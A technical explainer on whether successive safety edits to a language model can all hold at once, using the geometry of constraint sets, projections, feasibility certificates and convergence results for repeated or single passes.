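# Stacked safety edits: whether they converge, cycle or conflict as their number grows

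## Safety edits as constraints on a model

A safety edit is a change to a trained language model that aims to correct one behaviour, such as giving a harmful answer, leaking private data or making a biased association. Developers make these edits repeatedly over the life of a deployed model, and the edits made so far, in order, form a stack. Each new edit changes a model that earlier edits have altered, so it can partly undo them. Geometry offers a way to describe when this will happen. Each edit's requirement is met by a certain set of weight settings (the weights are the numbers that training adjusts), and applying the edit moves the model into that set.

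Developers patch models because retraining them with the fix included is slow and sometimes impossible. According to *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021), retraining a neural network can take days or weeks even for a small image classifier, the original data may be lost, private or subject to deletion rules, and a new run can introduce new faults while it removes the old one. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) adds that vendors typically release major versions once or twice a year, far too rarely for a fix that one customer needs now. Models may also need changes after release because of new regulations, outdated facts or the late discovery of copyrighted training material (*Composable Interventions for Language Models*, 2024).

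Updates between releases are now routine. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the change cut undesired responses by 65 to 80 percent. A year later, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed two documents for October 2026 on updates to a single model, GPT-6 Luna.

### The main kinds of edit

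Preference fine-tuning trains the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less so. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO). Unlearning reduces the model's ability to reproduce chosen content, either by training against that content or by disrupting the internal representations associated with it. Direct weight editing calculates a change to particular weight matrices, usually to replace a single fact. Activation steering shifts the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt, in a direction associated with the wanted behaviour, without changing the weights. A learned prefix is a short run of trained vectors that the developer places in front of every prompt. The one Arif and colleagues built for Llama-2-7B adds only 0.003 percent to the model's parameters.

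Preference fine-tuning, unlearning and direct editing normally change a model's weights. Steering vectors and prefixes leave the weights frozen and add extra numbers alongside them, so the geometry below applies to them only when several fixes must share the same vector or prefix.

### From a requirement to a set of weights

A model with *d* weights is a point in a space of *d* dimensions. An edit's constraint set is the set of all points that meet the edit's requirement. A requirement can be an equality or an inequality, and the difference matters later because an inequality can still hold after small changes to the weights in any direction.

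For an equality, suppose that the prompt "The president of the United States is" must produce a particular name. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, describe how direct editing turns this into an equation. The method picks one weight matrix $W_0$ inside the network. When the model reads the subject of the prompt, that matrix receives a vector $k$, the key, and turns it into another vector, the value. The method searches for a value $v$ that makes the model give the wanted answer, and then requires a change $\Delta$ to the matrix such that

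$$(W_0 + \Delta)\,k = v.$$

With $k$ and $v$ fixed, this equation is linear in the weights, even though the network as a whole is not. It has infinitely many solutions, which form a flat set, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a line or a plane. The method searches for the solution that least disturbs a collection of key-value pairs from the original training.

Safety requirements seldom fix an exact output. If someone asks for working malware, any of a hundred refusals will do. Let the refusal score $r(w)$ be the average log-probability that the model with weights $w$ gives to refusing openings, minus the average it gives to complying ones. (Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, use the same difference with the sign reversed as a stand-in for safety risk.) The requirement is then

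$$r(w) \ge c$$

for some threshold $c$. A model well inside this constraint set can absorb some later changes and still refuse. An equality offers no such slack, since almost any disturbance along the wrong direction breaks it.

One edit often has to satisfy several constraints at once. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered models that read both images and text to refuse questions outside a permitted set of subjects. Refusals of forbidden questions rose from 0 to 95 percent, but refusals of permitted questions also rose, from 0 to 97 percent. When the researchers added a mechanism that left permitted questions alone, refusals of those questions fell to 0.5 percent, while refusals of forbidden questions stayed at 95 percent. Refusing forbidden questions and answering permitted ones are separate constraints, and a developer who specifies only the first may get a model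 that refuses everything.

The feasible set consists of the weight settings that lie in every constraint set, and it may be empty. The violation of an edit is how far the current model is from meeting the edit's requirement. One can measure it as a distance in weight space or by behaviour, such as the error in an output or the share of harmful prompts that the model answers. Forgetting is the average violation of earlier edits after the developer has applied later ones. A projection is the move from the current weights to the nearest point of a constraint set. A pass is one run through the stack, applying each edit once.

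With only two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, every model is a point in the plane. Edit A requires $w_2 = 0$, so its constraint set is the horizontal axis. Edit B requires $w_1 = w_2$, so its constraint set is the diagonal. The two lines meet only at the origin, so the feasible set is that single point. From (4, 3), projecting onto A moves the model straight down to (4, 0). Projecting onto B then moves it at a right angle to the diagonal, to (2, 2), which completes one pass. Edit B now holds exactly, but the violation of edit A has risen from 0 to 2. A second pass moves the model to (2, 0) and then to (1, 1). With these two lines, each further pass halves the remaining distance to the origin.

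### Why training to zero error is a projection

For linear models, training on a constraint moves the model to exactly the nearest point that satisfies it. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) bases its analysis of sequential learning on this fact.

In a linear model with weight vector $w$, the output for an input $x$ is the weighted sum $x^\top w$. An edit supplies example inputs, which are the rows of a matrix $X$, and the outputs wanted for them, which are the entries of a vector $y$. Its constraint set is every $w$ with $Xw = y$. The model has more weights than the edit has independent examples, so infinitely many weight vectors satisfy this equation. Training starts from the previous edit's weights, $w_{t-1}$, and runs gradient descent on the squared error $\|Xw - y\|^2$ until it reaches zero.

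The gradient of that error is $2X^\top(Xw - y)$, which is a weighted sum of the rows of $X$. Every training step therefore moves the weights along those rows, and the total movement from $w_{t-1}$ to the endpoint $w_t$ is also a combination of them. Now take any other setting $w'$ that fits the examples. Both $Xw'$ and $Xw_t$ equal $y$, so $X(w' - w_t) = 0$. The difference between the two settings is thus at right angles to every row of $X$, and so to the whole path's displacement. By Pythagoras,

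$$\|w' - w_{t-1}\|^2 = \|w_t - w_{t-1}\|^2 + \|w' - w_t\|^2,$$

and $w'$ is farther from the starting point than $w_t$ is. Gradient descent has found the nearest weights that fit, without anyone asking it to stay close. The endpoint has a closed formula:

$$w_t = w_{t-1} + X^{+}\,(y - X w_{t-1}).$$

Here $w_{t-1}$ is the weight vector before the edit and $w_t$ the weight vector after it. $X w_{t-1}$ is what the old model outputs on the edit's examples, and $y - X w_{t-1}$ is the list of errors still to correct. $X^{+}$ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse of $X$, a matrix that converts those errors into the shortest weight change that removes them. With a single example $x$ the formula reduces to

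$$w_t = w_{t-1} + \frac{y - x^\top w_{t-1}}{\|x\|^2}\,x.$$

For edit B from the plane, the update gives the same point as the right-angle construction. The requirement $w_1 - w_2 = 0$ corresponds to $x = (1, -1)$ and $y = 0$. At $(4, 0)$ the output is 4, so the error to correct is $-4$, and $\|x\|^2$ is 2. The update adds $-4/2 = -2$ times $(1, -1)$, which moves the weights to $(2, 2)$.

Numerical analysts know the one-example rule as the Kaczmarz method for solving linear equations, and the rule for many examples as block Kaczmarz. In *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) prove that the entire training run is equivalent to a single gradient step of size 1 on a different loss, which is half the squared distance from the weights to the constraint set. Training an edit to convergence therefore removes all violation of its own constraints without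 taking other edits' constraints into account.

The equivalence holds only under certain conditions. If the developer stops training early, the weights don't reach the constraint set. Optimizers that rescale each weight separately, such as Adam, may not end at the nearest point. Which point is nearest also depends on how distance is measured. Gradient descent on a linear model minimises straight-line distance, whereas some repair methods, including the one in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), minimise the sum of the absolute changes. In that paper's toy network, changing one weight from 1 to −1.21, a change of 2.21, is enough to bring an output of 11 below a rival output of −11. Both papers on linear regression also assume that some setting of the weights satisfies every constraint. This may not be true for a stack of safety edits, so it has to be checked.

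A version of this result also holds for inequalities. *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023) treats tasks in which each example only has to fall on the correct side of a boundary. The constraint sets then have flat faces and an interior, and training with weak regularisation again acts as a sequence of projections, though these are harder to analyse. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) describes both cases as projections onto nonempty, closed, convex constraint sets, one for each task. A convex set contains the straight segment between any two of its points, and a closed set includes its boundary. A nonempty set with both properties has exactly one point nearest to any given weights. If the weights already satisfy an inequality, projecting onto its constraint set leaves them unchanged.

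Sotoudeh and Thakur provide a network small enough to follow two inequality edits by hand. It outputs −0.5 for the input 0.5, and −1 for the input 1.5. Edit P requires an output between −1 and −0.8 at input 0.5. Edit Q requires an output between −0.2 and 0 at input 1.5. The authors restructure the network so that its outputs depend linearly on changes to the weights of one layer:

- output at 0.5: $-0.5 - 0.5\Delta_2$
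- output at 1.5: $-1 - 1.5\Delta_2 + 1.5\Delta_3 + \Delta_4$

Suppose a developer applies P and then Q, each by projection. The smallest change that satisfies P is $\Delta_2 = 0.6$, which brings the output at 0.5 to −0.8. It also lowers the output at 1.5 from −1 to −1.9, farther from satisfying Q. Projecting onto Q then raises that output to −0.2, but it also reduces $\Delta_2$ to about 0.14, which raises the output at 0.5 to about −0.57. Q is now satisfied, but more than three quarters of the improvement on P has been lost. The edits are compatible, since setting $\Delta_2 = 0.6$, $\Delta_3 = 0.8$ and $\Delta_4 = 0.5$ satisfies both. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this problem by solving for all the requirements together with linear programming.

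### What can happen to a stack

If a developer keeps making passes over convex constraint sets that share a point, the weights converge to a point that satisfies every constraint. For edits A and B, that point is the origin.

The weights can cycle when the feasible set is empty. Suppose edit B instead requires $w_2 = 1$, a line parallel to edit A's. Projecting (4, 0) onto edit B's line gives (4, 1), projecting that onto edit A's line returns to (4, 0), and every later pass repeats these two steps. The loop that repeated passes approach is called a limit cycle. Each edit in the loop passes its test immediately after it is applied, so anyone who tests only the latest edit can easily miss the cycling.

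Most developers will apply an edit once, test it and ship the model, without making repeated passes. The danger is then a silent conflict, in which the new edit passes its own test but weakens an earlier one while scores on general benchmarks stay flat. This can happen even when the feasible set is not empty, as with edits P and Q. Meng and colleagues observed this pattern when they applied pairs of safety, privacy and fairness defences to language models. In some pairs, the later defence reduced the risk it targeted while the earlier protection weakened, and scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, mostly stayed close to those of the undefended models. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* reports a similar result on general benchmarks for 310 combinations of editing, unlearning and compression.

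A developer checking for conflicts between safety edits would have to look for some safety scores falling as others rise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) system card scores successive versions of an earlier model, GPT-5.5 Instant, by the share of responses that avoid disallowed content. Between the May and June updates, the self-harm score rose from 0.875 to 0.937, while the score for hate fell from 1.000 to 0.965 and the score for sexual content involving minors fell from 0.991 to 0.939. It is unclear whether this reflects a conflict between edits, because OpenAI does not break down what each update changed, gives no significance test for May against June, and warns that its evaluations vary somewhat from run to run.

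Large-scale editing also risks collapse, in which the model loses both the edits and its general abilities. Liu and colleagues distinguish collapse from forgetting because its consequences are worse. A model that can no longer handle basic language is unusable, and further edits cannot repair it. The constraint set for an edit covers only what that edit requires, so it does not protect grammar, arithmetic or any other existing ability unless the developer adds that protection. A long series of projections can therefore move the weights far from where they started, even though each one moves them only as far as its edit requires.

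## Checking whether all the edits can hold at once

When some edits in a stack stop holding, either no weight settings satisfy every edit, or such settings exist and the editing method failed to reach them. A better method helps only in the second case, so a developer should find out which case applies before blaming the method. If the constraints are linear, the developer can test this exactly. For a real network, the best available test is to train on all the edits together and check which ones remain unsatisfied.

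### Equalities: the rank test

Suppose every edit demands exact outputs from a linear model. Collect the example inputs of all the edits as the rows of one matrix $M$, and the wanted outputs in a vector $b$. The feasible set is then the set of solutions of $Mw = b$. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The test appends $b$ to $M$ as an extra column and compares the two ranks:

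$$\text{some } w \text{ satisfies every edit} \iff \operatorname{rank}(M) = \operatorname{rank}([M \mid b]).$$

The rank rises when some combination of the inputs cancels to zero while the same combination of the outputs does not. Edits A and B from the plane require $w_2 = 0$ and $w_1 - w_2 = 0$, and a new edit C requires $w_1 = 1$. Any two of these edits have a common solution, but all three together do not, because adding A to B gives $w_1 = 0$, which contradicts C. The inputs (0, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 0) have rank 2, and appending the outputs 0, 0 and 1 raises the rank to 3.

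If the inputs are linearly independent, the edits are compatible whatever outputs they require. A model with $d$ weights can have at most $d$ independent inputs. After that, every new input is a linear combination of earlier ones, and the edits are compatible only if its output is the same combination of their outputs.

In direct weight editing, this limit is much lower than the number of weights suggests. Each edit requires $(W_0 + \Delta)k = v$ for its key $k$. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 16,000 columns holds 64 million weights, but each key has only 16,000 entries, so at most 16,000 keys can be linearly independent. The 4,000 rows don't raise the limit, because every edit constrains all of them.

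The computed answer also depends on a tolerance. Rounding makes exact dependence rare, so software ignores differences below some cutoff, which determines whether two nearly identical keys count as one or two.

### Inequalities: certificates of infeasibility

To prove that a set of inequalities is compatible, one only has to produce a weight setting that satisfies them. Proving the opposite looks harder, since nobody can try every setting. Farkas' lemma guarantees that a short proof exists whenever the inequalities are linear. Nemirovski (2018), in *Introduction to Linear Optimization*, derives the version needed here: the system $Mw \le b$ has no solution exactly when there are numbers $\lambda_i \ge 0$, one for each inequality, such that

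$$M^\top \lambda = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad b^\top \lambda < 0.$$

Multiplying each inequality by its $\lambda_i$ and adding the results cancels the left side, leaving the contradiction that 0 is at most some negative number. The $\lambda_i$ are therefore a certificate of infeasibility, which anyone can check by arithmetic.

Take a model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, and three edits that require $x + y \le 1$, $x \ge 0.6$ and $y \ge 0.6$. The weights could represent the model's tendency to refuse questions on two dangerous subjects, with the first edit capping refusals overall. Every pair of edits is compatible, since (0.6, 0.4) satisfies the first and second, (0.4, 0.6) the first and third, and (0.6, 0.6) the second and third. But adding the last two gives $x + y \ge 1.2$, which contradicts the first. In the certificate, each edit has a multiplier of 1, and the inequalities sum to $0 \le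 1 - 0.6 - 0.6 = -0.2$.

Such a certificate obviously rules out a solution. Surprisingly, the lemma also guarantees that one always exists when there is no solution. Nemirovski points out that a weighted sum of the original inequalities is enough to derive the contradiction, however long and nonlinear an argument someone might otherwise need. Linear programming software can find the weights.

The certificate also shows which edits conflict, since those with non-zero weights cannot all hold at once, whatever the other edits require. In the example, the shortfall of 0.2 is spread over three edits of equal weight, so loosening each threshold by about 0.067 would make them compatible.

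Many stacks will mix equalities with inequalities. The same method covers both, but an equality's weight may be negative. In one of Nemirovski's examples, the requirements are $x_1 + x_2 > 0$, $x_1 - x_2 = 3$ and $2x_1 \le 2$. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives the contradiction $0 > 1$.

Nemirovski notes that the result for linear inequalities does not extend to quadratic ones in general, and that if it did, there would be no difficult optimization problems. The requirements on a real network are nonlinear in its weights, so a stack of them can be infeasible without any short proof that it is.

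### Why pairwise tests cannot certify a stack

A natural check is to test each new edit against every earlier one. Any incompatible pair makes the whole stack infeasible, but the stack can still be infeasible when every pair is compatible, as the example with $x$ and $y$ shows. Helly's theorem gives the group size that needs to be tested when the sets are convex. If every $d + 1$ sets in a finite family of convex sets in $d$ dimensions share a point, then all of them share a point.

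In one dimension, testing pairs is enough. This would be the case if every edit only set limits on the strength of a single steering vector. Two dimensions require testing triples. Nemirovski shows that the group size $d + 1$ cannot be lowered. In the example, $d$ edits each require a different weight to be at most 0, and one more edit requires the sum of the weights to be at least 1. Any $d$ of these edits are compatible, but all $d + 1$ together are not. So with 1,000 weights, a stack of 1,001 edits can fail even though every group of 1,000 passes.

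Testing larger groups soon becomes impractical. Thirty edits in 10 dimensions form 435 pairs but more than 54 million groups of 11. Solving for all 30 edits at once takes far less computation and shows whether they can all hold together.

### How feasibility changes with the number of edits

Suppose the current model fails $N$ requirements, and requirement $i$ improves whenever the weight change $u$ satisfies $a_i^\top u > 0$ for some vector $a_i$. The changes that improve requirement $i$ form a half-space, one side of a flat boundary through the origin. In a linear model, if some direction improves all $N$ requirements, a long enough step in that direction meets every threshold. If no direction improves them all, the stack is infeasible.

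For random half-spaces, the mathematician J. G. Wendel found the exact chance of a common non-zero point in 1962. The vectors $a_i$ must be independent draws from a distribution that is symmetric about the origin and gives no weight to any single hyperplane through it. The probability is then

$$P = \frac{1}{2^{N-1}} \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N-1}{i}.$$

Hug and Schneider (2021), in *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones*, write this as the probability that a Binomial$(N-1, 1/2)$ variable is at most $d - 1$, which is the chance of getting at most $d - 1$ heads in $N - 1$ tosses of a fair coin.

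The proof is a matter of counting regions. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, credits Wendel with the theorem and sketches the count. Let $C(N, d)$ be the number of regions into which $N$ hyperplanes through the origin divide the space. The existing hyperplanes cut a new one into $C(N, d-1)$ pieces, and each piece splits an old region in two. Therefore

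$$C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d-1).$$

Each region corresponds to choosing one side of every hyperplane. There are $2^N$ ways to choose sides, all equally likely by symmetry, and $C(N, d)$ of them leave a common region, so the chance that one exists is $C(N, d)/2^N$. For example, four lines through the origin divide the plane into eight sectors, and there are 16 ways to choose sides, so the chance is one half.

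The count requires general position, which means that no $d$ of the vectors are linearly dependent. Under that condition, the count does not depend on the vectors' directions, and *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls* (2026) gives a new proof of this. Cover's 1965 function counting theorem is a version of the result that counts how many ways of sorting points into two classes a single artificial neuron can learn. Orhan (2014) explains that version in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*.

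With $d = 10$ the formula gives these values:

| Number of edits, $N$ | Chance that all are compatible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.03 |
| 40 | 0.0005 |

The chance is always one half at $N = 2d$. Cover shows that if random requirements arrive one at a time, the average number that remain jointly solvable is also $2d$. Hug and Schneider prove that as $d$ grows, the chance tends to 1 if $N$ stays a fixed proportion below $2d$, and to 0 if it stays a fixed proportion above. The width of the transition grows only as $\sqrt{d}$, so the drop becomes sharper relative to $2d$ in higher dimensions. Their formula implies that for $d = 10{,}000$ the chance falls from about 97 percent to 3 percent between roughly 19,730 and 20,270 edits, so there would be very little warning before a stack of random edits became unsolvable.

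Real edits are not random, which can raise or lower the chance that they can all hold at once. If the draws are independent but lopsided, so that edits tend to pull the weights the same way, that chance is at least as high as the formula gives, because the balanced case is the worst one. This is a theorem of Wagner and Welzl for continuous distributions, which Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser (2021) restate and extend in *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull*. But safety edits may well not be independent. A developer who makes a model refuse questions about synthesising a poison will often add an edit that keeps it answering questions about treating poisoning. Because the prompts are similar but the demands are opposed, the two vectors may point in nearly opposite directions. If they are exactly opposite, no change improves both requirements, however many weights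 the model has.

Edits also don't spread over all the weights. MEMIT, a direct editing method that inserts many facts in one batch, changes only one matrix in each of a few layers. *MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025) applied it to layers 4 to 8 of a small Qwen model. The edits' directions may also overlap. If the vectors $a_i$ all lie in a 10-dimensional subspace of a space with billions of dimensions, only the part of the weight change inside that subspace affects any of them, and $d$ in the formula is 10.

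The relevant dimension is the number of independent directions in which the edits require the weights to change and the method can change them. The parameter count is only an upper limit on this number. A developer can estimate the dimension by computing the gradient of each requirement with respect to the editable weights, stacking the gradients in a matrix and finding its rank.

### Edits that share a key

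An editing method can create a contradiction between requirements that are compatible. MEMIT, for example, computes an edit's key from the subject of the sentence and the words before it, so "John Smith now plays basketball" and "John Smith comes from England" have the same key but need different values. The equations $Wk = v_1$ and $Wk = v_2$ fail the rank test because one matrix cannot turn one input into two different outputs. Dong and colleagues call this a key collision.

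One experiment tested how sharing a subject affects MEMIT's edits, using two sets of 100 facts with the same relations and objects. In one set every fact was about John Smith, and in the other every fact had its own subject. When the subjects were distinct, larger batches hardly affected MEMIT's success. When every fact was about John Smith, success fell sharply at a batch of two and dropped below 50 percent at ten. At a batch of 100, MEMIT succeeded on 27 to 38 percent of the same-subject edits across four models, compared with 99 or 100 percent of the edits with distinct subjects.

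MEMIT solves for the whole batch of edits by least squares, so its solution is a compromise between any incompatible targets. When all the keys are identical, it moves the output towards the average of the target values, which might not produce any of the intended answers.

A person can be both a basketball player and from England, but the edits conflict because the editing method computes a separate value for each fact. Dong and colleagues' remedy, MEMIT-Merge, searches for a single value that makes the model give all the right answers for a subject. This raised success on the 100 John Smith facts to between 51 and 71 percent. The remaining failures could mean that no single value works for all 100 facts, or that the search did not find one. Two edits would truly contradict each other if they required different answers to the same prompt, such as England and China for John Smith's origin,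 because no choice of keys or layers can satisfy both.

The same experiment shows that high locality can be misleading. Locality is the share of unrelated prompts on which an edited model still answers as it did before. On the small Qwen model, MEMIT's locality was 100 percent for the John Smith facts and 90 percent for the distinct subjects. As the researchers suggest, the perfect score probably reflects failure, because edits that barely take effect disturb very little.

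Keys can also overlap without being identical. Dong and colleagues found that success fell as the average distance between keys shrank. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out what such overlap does to edits applied one after another. After $n$ edits, the output for the key of edit $j$ has moved away from its target by

$$\sum_{i=j+1}^{n} p(k_i, k_j)\,\delta_i, \qquad p(k_i, k_j) = \frac{k_i^\top C^{-1} k_j}{k_i^\top C^{-1} k_i}.$$

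Here $\delta_i$ is the change in output required for edit $i$ when the method applied it, and $C$ describes how the keys of the model's existing knowledge vary together. The coefficient $p$ measures how much two keys overlap after a rescaling that removes those correlations. It is 1 when the rescaled keys coincide and 0 when they are orthogonal, in which case the later edit does not affect the earlier one.

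Hu and colleagues computed the overlap $p$ for all pairs among 128 facts in 11 models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, and found non-zero values in every layer of every model. Most values were close to 0, especially in the larger models, but a few were very large. Hu and colleagues attribute the overlap to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly orthogonal. In the first layer of GPT-J, the keys for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had an overlap of 1.00, so editing Mayakovsky's native language to French in that layer would also change Bukovsky's to French.

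Keys that overlap but remain linearly independent still pass the rank test, so some setting of the matrix satisfies all the edits exactly. Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason why long sequences of edits fail, but their derivation supports this only for an update formula that makes each edit without solving again for the earlier ones.

### Feasible sets that are small or far away

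Weights that satisfy every edit may be far from the original model's weights. Suppose a linear model has two weights, both starting at zero. One edit requires an output of 0 for the key (1, 0), and another requires an output of 1 for a key of length 1 at an angle $\theta$ to the first. The only solution is $w = (0, 1/\sin\theta)$. Its distance from the starting weights is 1 when the angle is 90 degrees, 5.8 at 10 degrees and 57 at 1 degree. As the angle shrinks, the edits contradict each other only when it reaches 0.

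A large weight change is likely to disturb other things the model does. If the developer forbids changes longer than 10, that limit is another convex constraint. The edits at 10 degrees satisfy it, but those at 1 degree do not. The failure at 1 degree would look much like a contradiction, but the developer could fix it by relaxing the limit or making the keys more distinct.

A feasible set can also be nearby but tiny. In the example with $x + y \le 1$, lowering both minimums from 0.6 to 0.5 makes the edits compatible, but only at the point (0.5, 0.5), so almost any later change to the weights will break one of them. With minimums of 0.4, there is a small triangle of solutions. A linear program that makes the smallest slack as large as possible distinguishes these cases with one number. It returns about −0.067 for minimums of 0.6, 0 for 0.5, and 0.067 for 0.4.

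### Fitting all the edits jointly

Such exact calculations are infeasible for most safety edits, so the practical test is to fit all the edits jointly, starting from the original model, and inspect the remaining violations. *Algorithms and Convergence Results of Projection Methods for Inconsistent Feasibility Problems* (Censor and Zaknoon, 2018) reviews the underlying theory. When constraint sets may have no common point, one can minimise a proximity function, which measures the total violation. A common choice is a weighted sum of the squared distances from $w$ to the constraint sets. This sum is zero only at a point that satisfies every constraint.

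For the three edits with minimums of 0.6, the equally weighted sum of squared distances is smallest at (0.55, 0.55). There $x + y$ exceeds its limit by 0.10, and $x$ and $y$ each fall short by 0.05, so all three edits are violated, but only slightly. When the constraints are linear, these violations also give a Farkas certificate. Dividing each violation by the squared length of its coefficient vector, which is 2 for the first edit and 1 for the others, gives three equal weights of 0.05. These are the weights of the earlier certificate, scaled down.

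Repeatedly applying the edits in turn is a poor substitute for fitting them all jointly, because the weights may cycle. The joint fit should also include whatever the developer needs to preserve, such as answers to permitted questions.

The result is easier to interpret when the fit succeeds. If every violation disappears and the model keeps its general abilities, the edits are compatible, and earlier failures came from the way the developer applied them. If the violations disappear only after very large weight changes, the feasible set is probably far from the starting weights.

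A failed fit is less conclusive than a successful one, because training may have stopped too early or settled in a poor region. The developer can train for longer, start from different random seeds and allow changes in more layers. If the extra layers remove the violations, the conflict came from restricting the edit to too few weights. If the same few edits keep failing together, a real contradiction becomes more likely, and reading their prompts side by side may reveal it. If it doesn't, the developer can remove one edit from the group at a time and refit. The edit stays out if the others still fail and goes back in if they fit. This continues until removing any one of the remaining edits lets the others fit. The final group may contain three or more edits, any two of which are compatible.

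## Applying compatible edits: one pass, repeated passes and order

Even if a developer knows from a joint fit that some weight setting satisfies every edit in the stack, applying the edits one at a time may not reach such a setting. Repeated passes converge to one if the edits' constraint sets are convex (without a common solution, the weights would cycle instead). A single pass can undo most of the early edits and leave the weights almost as far from the common solution as they were at the start. How much survives depends on the angles between the edits and the order in which the developer applies them.

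Let $T$ be the number of edits in the stack and $k$ the number of edits applied so far, counting repeats, so $k = nT$ after $n$ passes.

### Why repeated passes converge

John von Neumann proved that if two flat constraint sets share a point, repeatedly projecting onto one and then the other brings the weights to the shared point nearest to where they started. Israel Halperin extended this in 1962 to any finite number of flat sets visited in a fixed cycle. The Kaczmarz method, which Stefan Kaczmarz proposed in 1937, is the same procedure for single linear equations. Dereziński and Dong (2026), in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*, call it the earliest known example of stochastic gradient descent, the family of methods used to train language models.

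Pythagoras explains the convergence. Let $w^*$ be any common solution. Projecting onto a flat set that contains $w^*$ moves the weights at a right angle to the line from the new point to $w^*$, so

$$\|w_t - w^*\|^2 = \|w_{t-1} - w^*\|^2 - \|w_t - w_{t-1}\|^2.$$

Every move reduces the squared distance to $w^*$ by the move's squared length. If the weights start at distance $D$ from $w^*$, the squared lengths of all the moves can't add up to more than $D^2$, however many passes are made, so the moves must shrink towards zero. Each pass visits every constraint set, so once all the moves in a pass are tiny, the weights are close to all the sets. For other convex sets, the reduction is at least the move's squared length, and the argument still works.

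This reasoning depends on repetition. In a single pass the developer visits each set only once, and the limit of $D^2$ applies to the sum of the squared lengths of the moves. A hundred moves of length $D/10$ reach that limit but cover a total distance of $10D$, which is more than enough to carry the weights away from an edit applied early on.

### Two edits at an angle

Take two edits in the plane whose constraint lines cross at an angle $a$. The crossing point is the only common solution. Suppose the developer has just applied edit 1, leaving the weights on its line at distance 1 from the crossing. Projecting onto line 2 puts them at distance $\cos a$ from the crossing, and the perpendicular distance from there back to line 1 is

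$$\text{violation of edit 1} = \cos(a)\,\sin(a).$$

This peaks at 0.5 at 45 degrees and falls to 0.17 at both 10 and 80 degrees, for different reasons. At 80 degrees, edit 2 moves the weights most of the way to the crossing, where both edits hold. At 10 degrees, the weights barely get closer to the crossing, but the lines are so close together that a point on one is never far from the other.

Each further projection multiplies the distance to the crossing by $\cos a$. At 60 degrees the distance halves every time. At 10 degrees it takes about 45 projections to halve. After $n$ passes the violation of edit 1 is $\cos^{2n-1}(a)\sin(a)$, which gives these values:

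| Angle | Violation after 1 pass | After 5 passes | After 20 passes | Distance to the solution after 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.99 |
| 10° | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.096 | 0.55 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 0.031 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 |
| 80° | 0.17 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 |

The most harmful angle shrinks with repetition, from 45 degrees after one pass to about 18 after five and about 9 after twenty. In their 2022 paper on linear regression, Evron and colleagues prove that this also happens when each edit has many examples. They use the result to correct an earlier claim by Doan and colleagues that similar tasks carry the higher risk of forgetting. That claim rested on a loose upper bound, and after a single pass intermediate angles cause the most forgetting.

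A small violation also doesn't imply a small distance. In the row for 1 degree, both edits hold to within 0.02, although the weights have barely moved towards the solution. With only two edits this hardly matters, since the developer cares about behaviour, but it does matter if more edits are coming. As long as $w^*$ satisfies the new edits too, they can't increase the distance to $w^*$, and no edit's violation can exceed that distance. Being close to a common solution therefore protects a stack against later compatible edits in a way that small violations alone do not.

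Edits with several examples act along several directions, so describing a pair takes a set of angles, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one edit's inputs and any direction in the other's. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen. Evron and colleagues show that edit 2 leaves edit 1 fully intact, whatever outputs the two compatible edits require, if and only if every principal angle is 0 or 90 degrees.

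For example, suppose edit 1 sets the outputs for the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and edit 2 sets those for (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The angles are 0 and 90 degrees. Because the edits are compatible, both require the same output for the shared input, and edit 1 has already produced it. Edit 2 then changes only the third weight, which has no effect on edit 1. If edit 2's second input tilted slightly towards (0, 1, 0), edit 2 would also change the second weight and disturb edit 1.

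### Why a single pass carries no guarantee

After one pass through two edits, the first can be violated by at most half the starting distance from the solution, but in a longer stack the violation can be nearly the whole distance. Suppose there are 91 edits in the plane whose lines all pass through one point, each rotated by one degree from the last. The weights start on the first line at distance 1 from the crossing, which is the solution. Each later edit moves them by less than 0.018 and leaves the previous edit violated by about 0.017, so checking each new edit only against its predecessor would show almost no problem. But after 90 of these steps the weights lie on a line perpendicular to the first, still $\cos(1°)^{90} = 0.986$ from the solution, and edit 1 is violated by that same amount.

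Evron and colleagues prove a general version for a linear model that starts from zero weights and trains on each edit until its error on that edit is zero. They assume that some weight vector of length at most 1 satisfies every edit. They also assume that no edit's data matrix has a singular value above 1, so a change in the weights never produces a larger change in the edit's outputs. They define forgetting as the squared output error averaged over the edits applied so far, which lies between 0 and 1 under these assumptions. Their Theorem 7 states that after one pass over $k$ edits, the worst-case forgetting is at least $1 - c/\sqrt{k}$ for some constant $c$.

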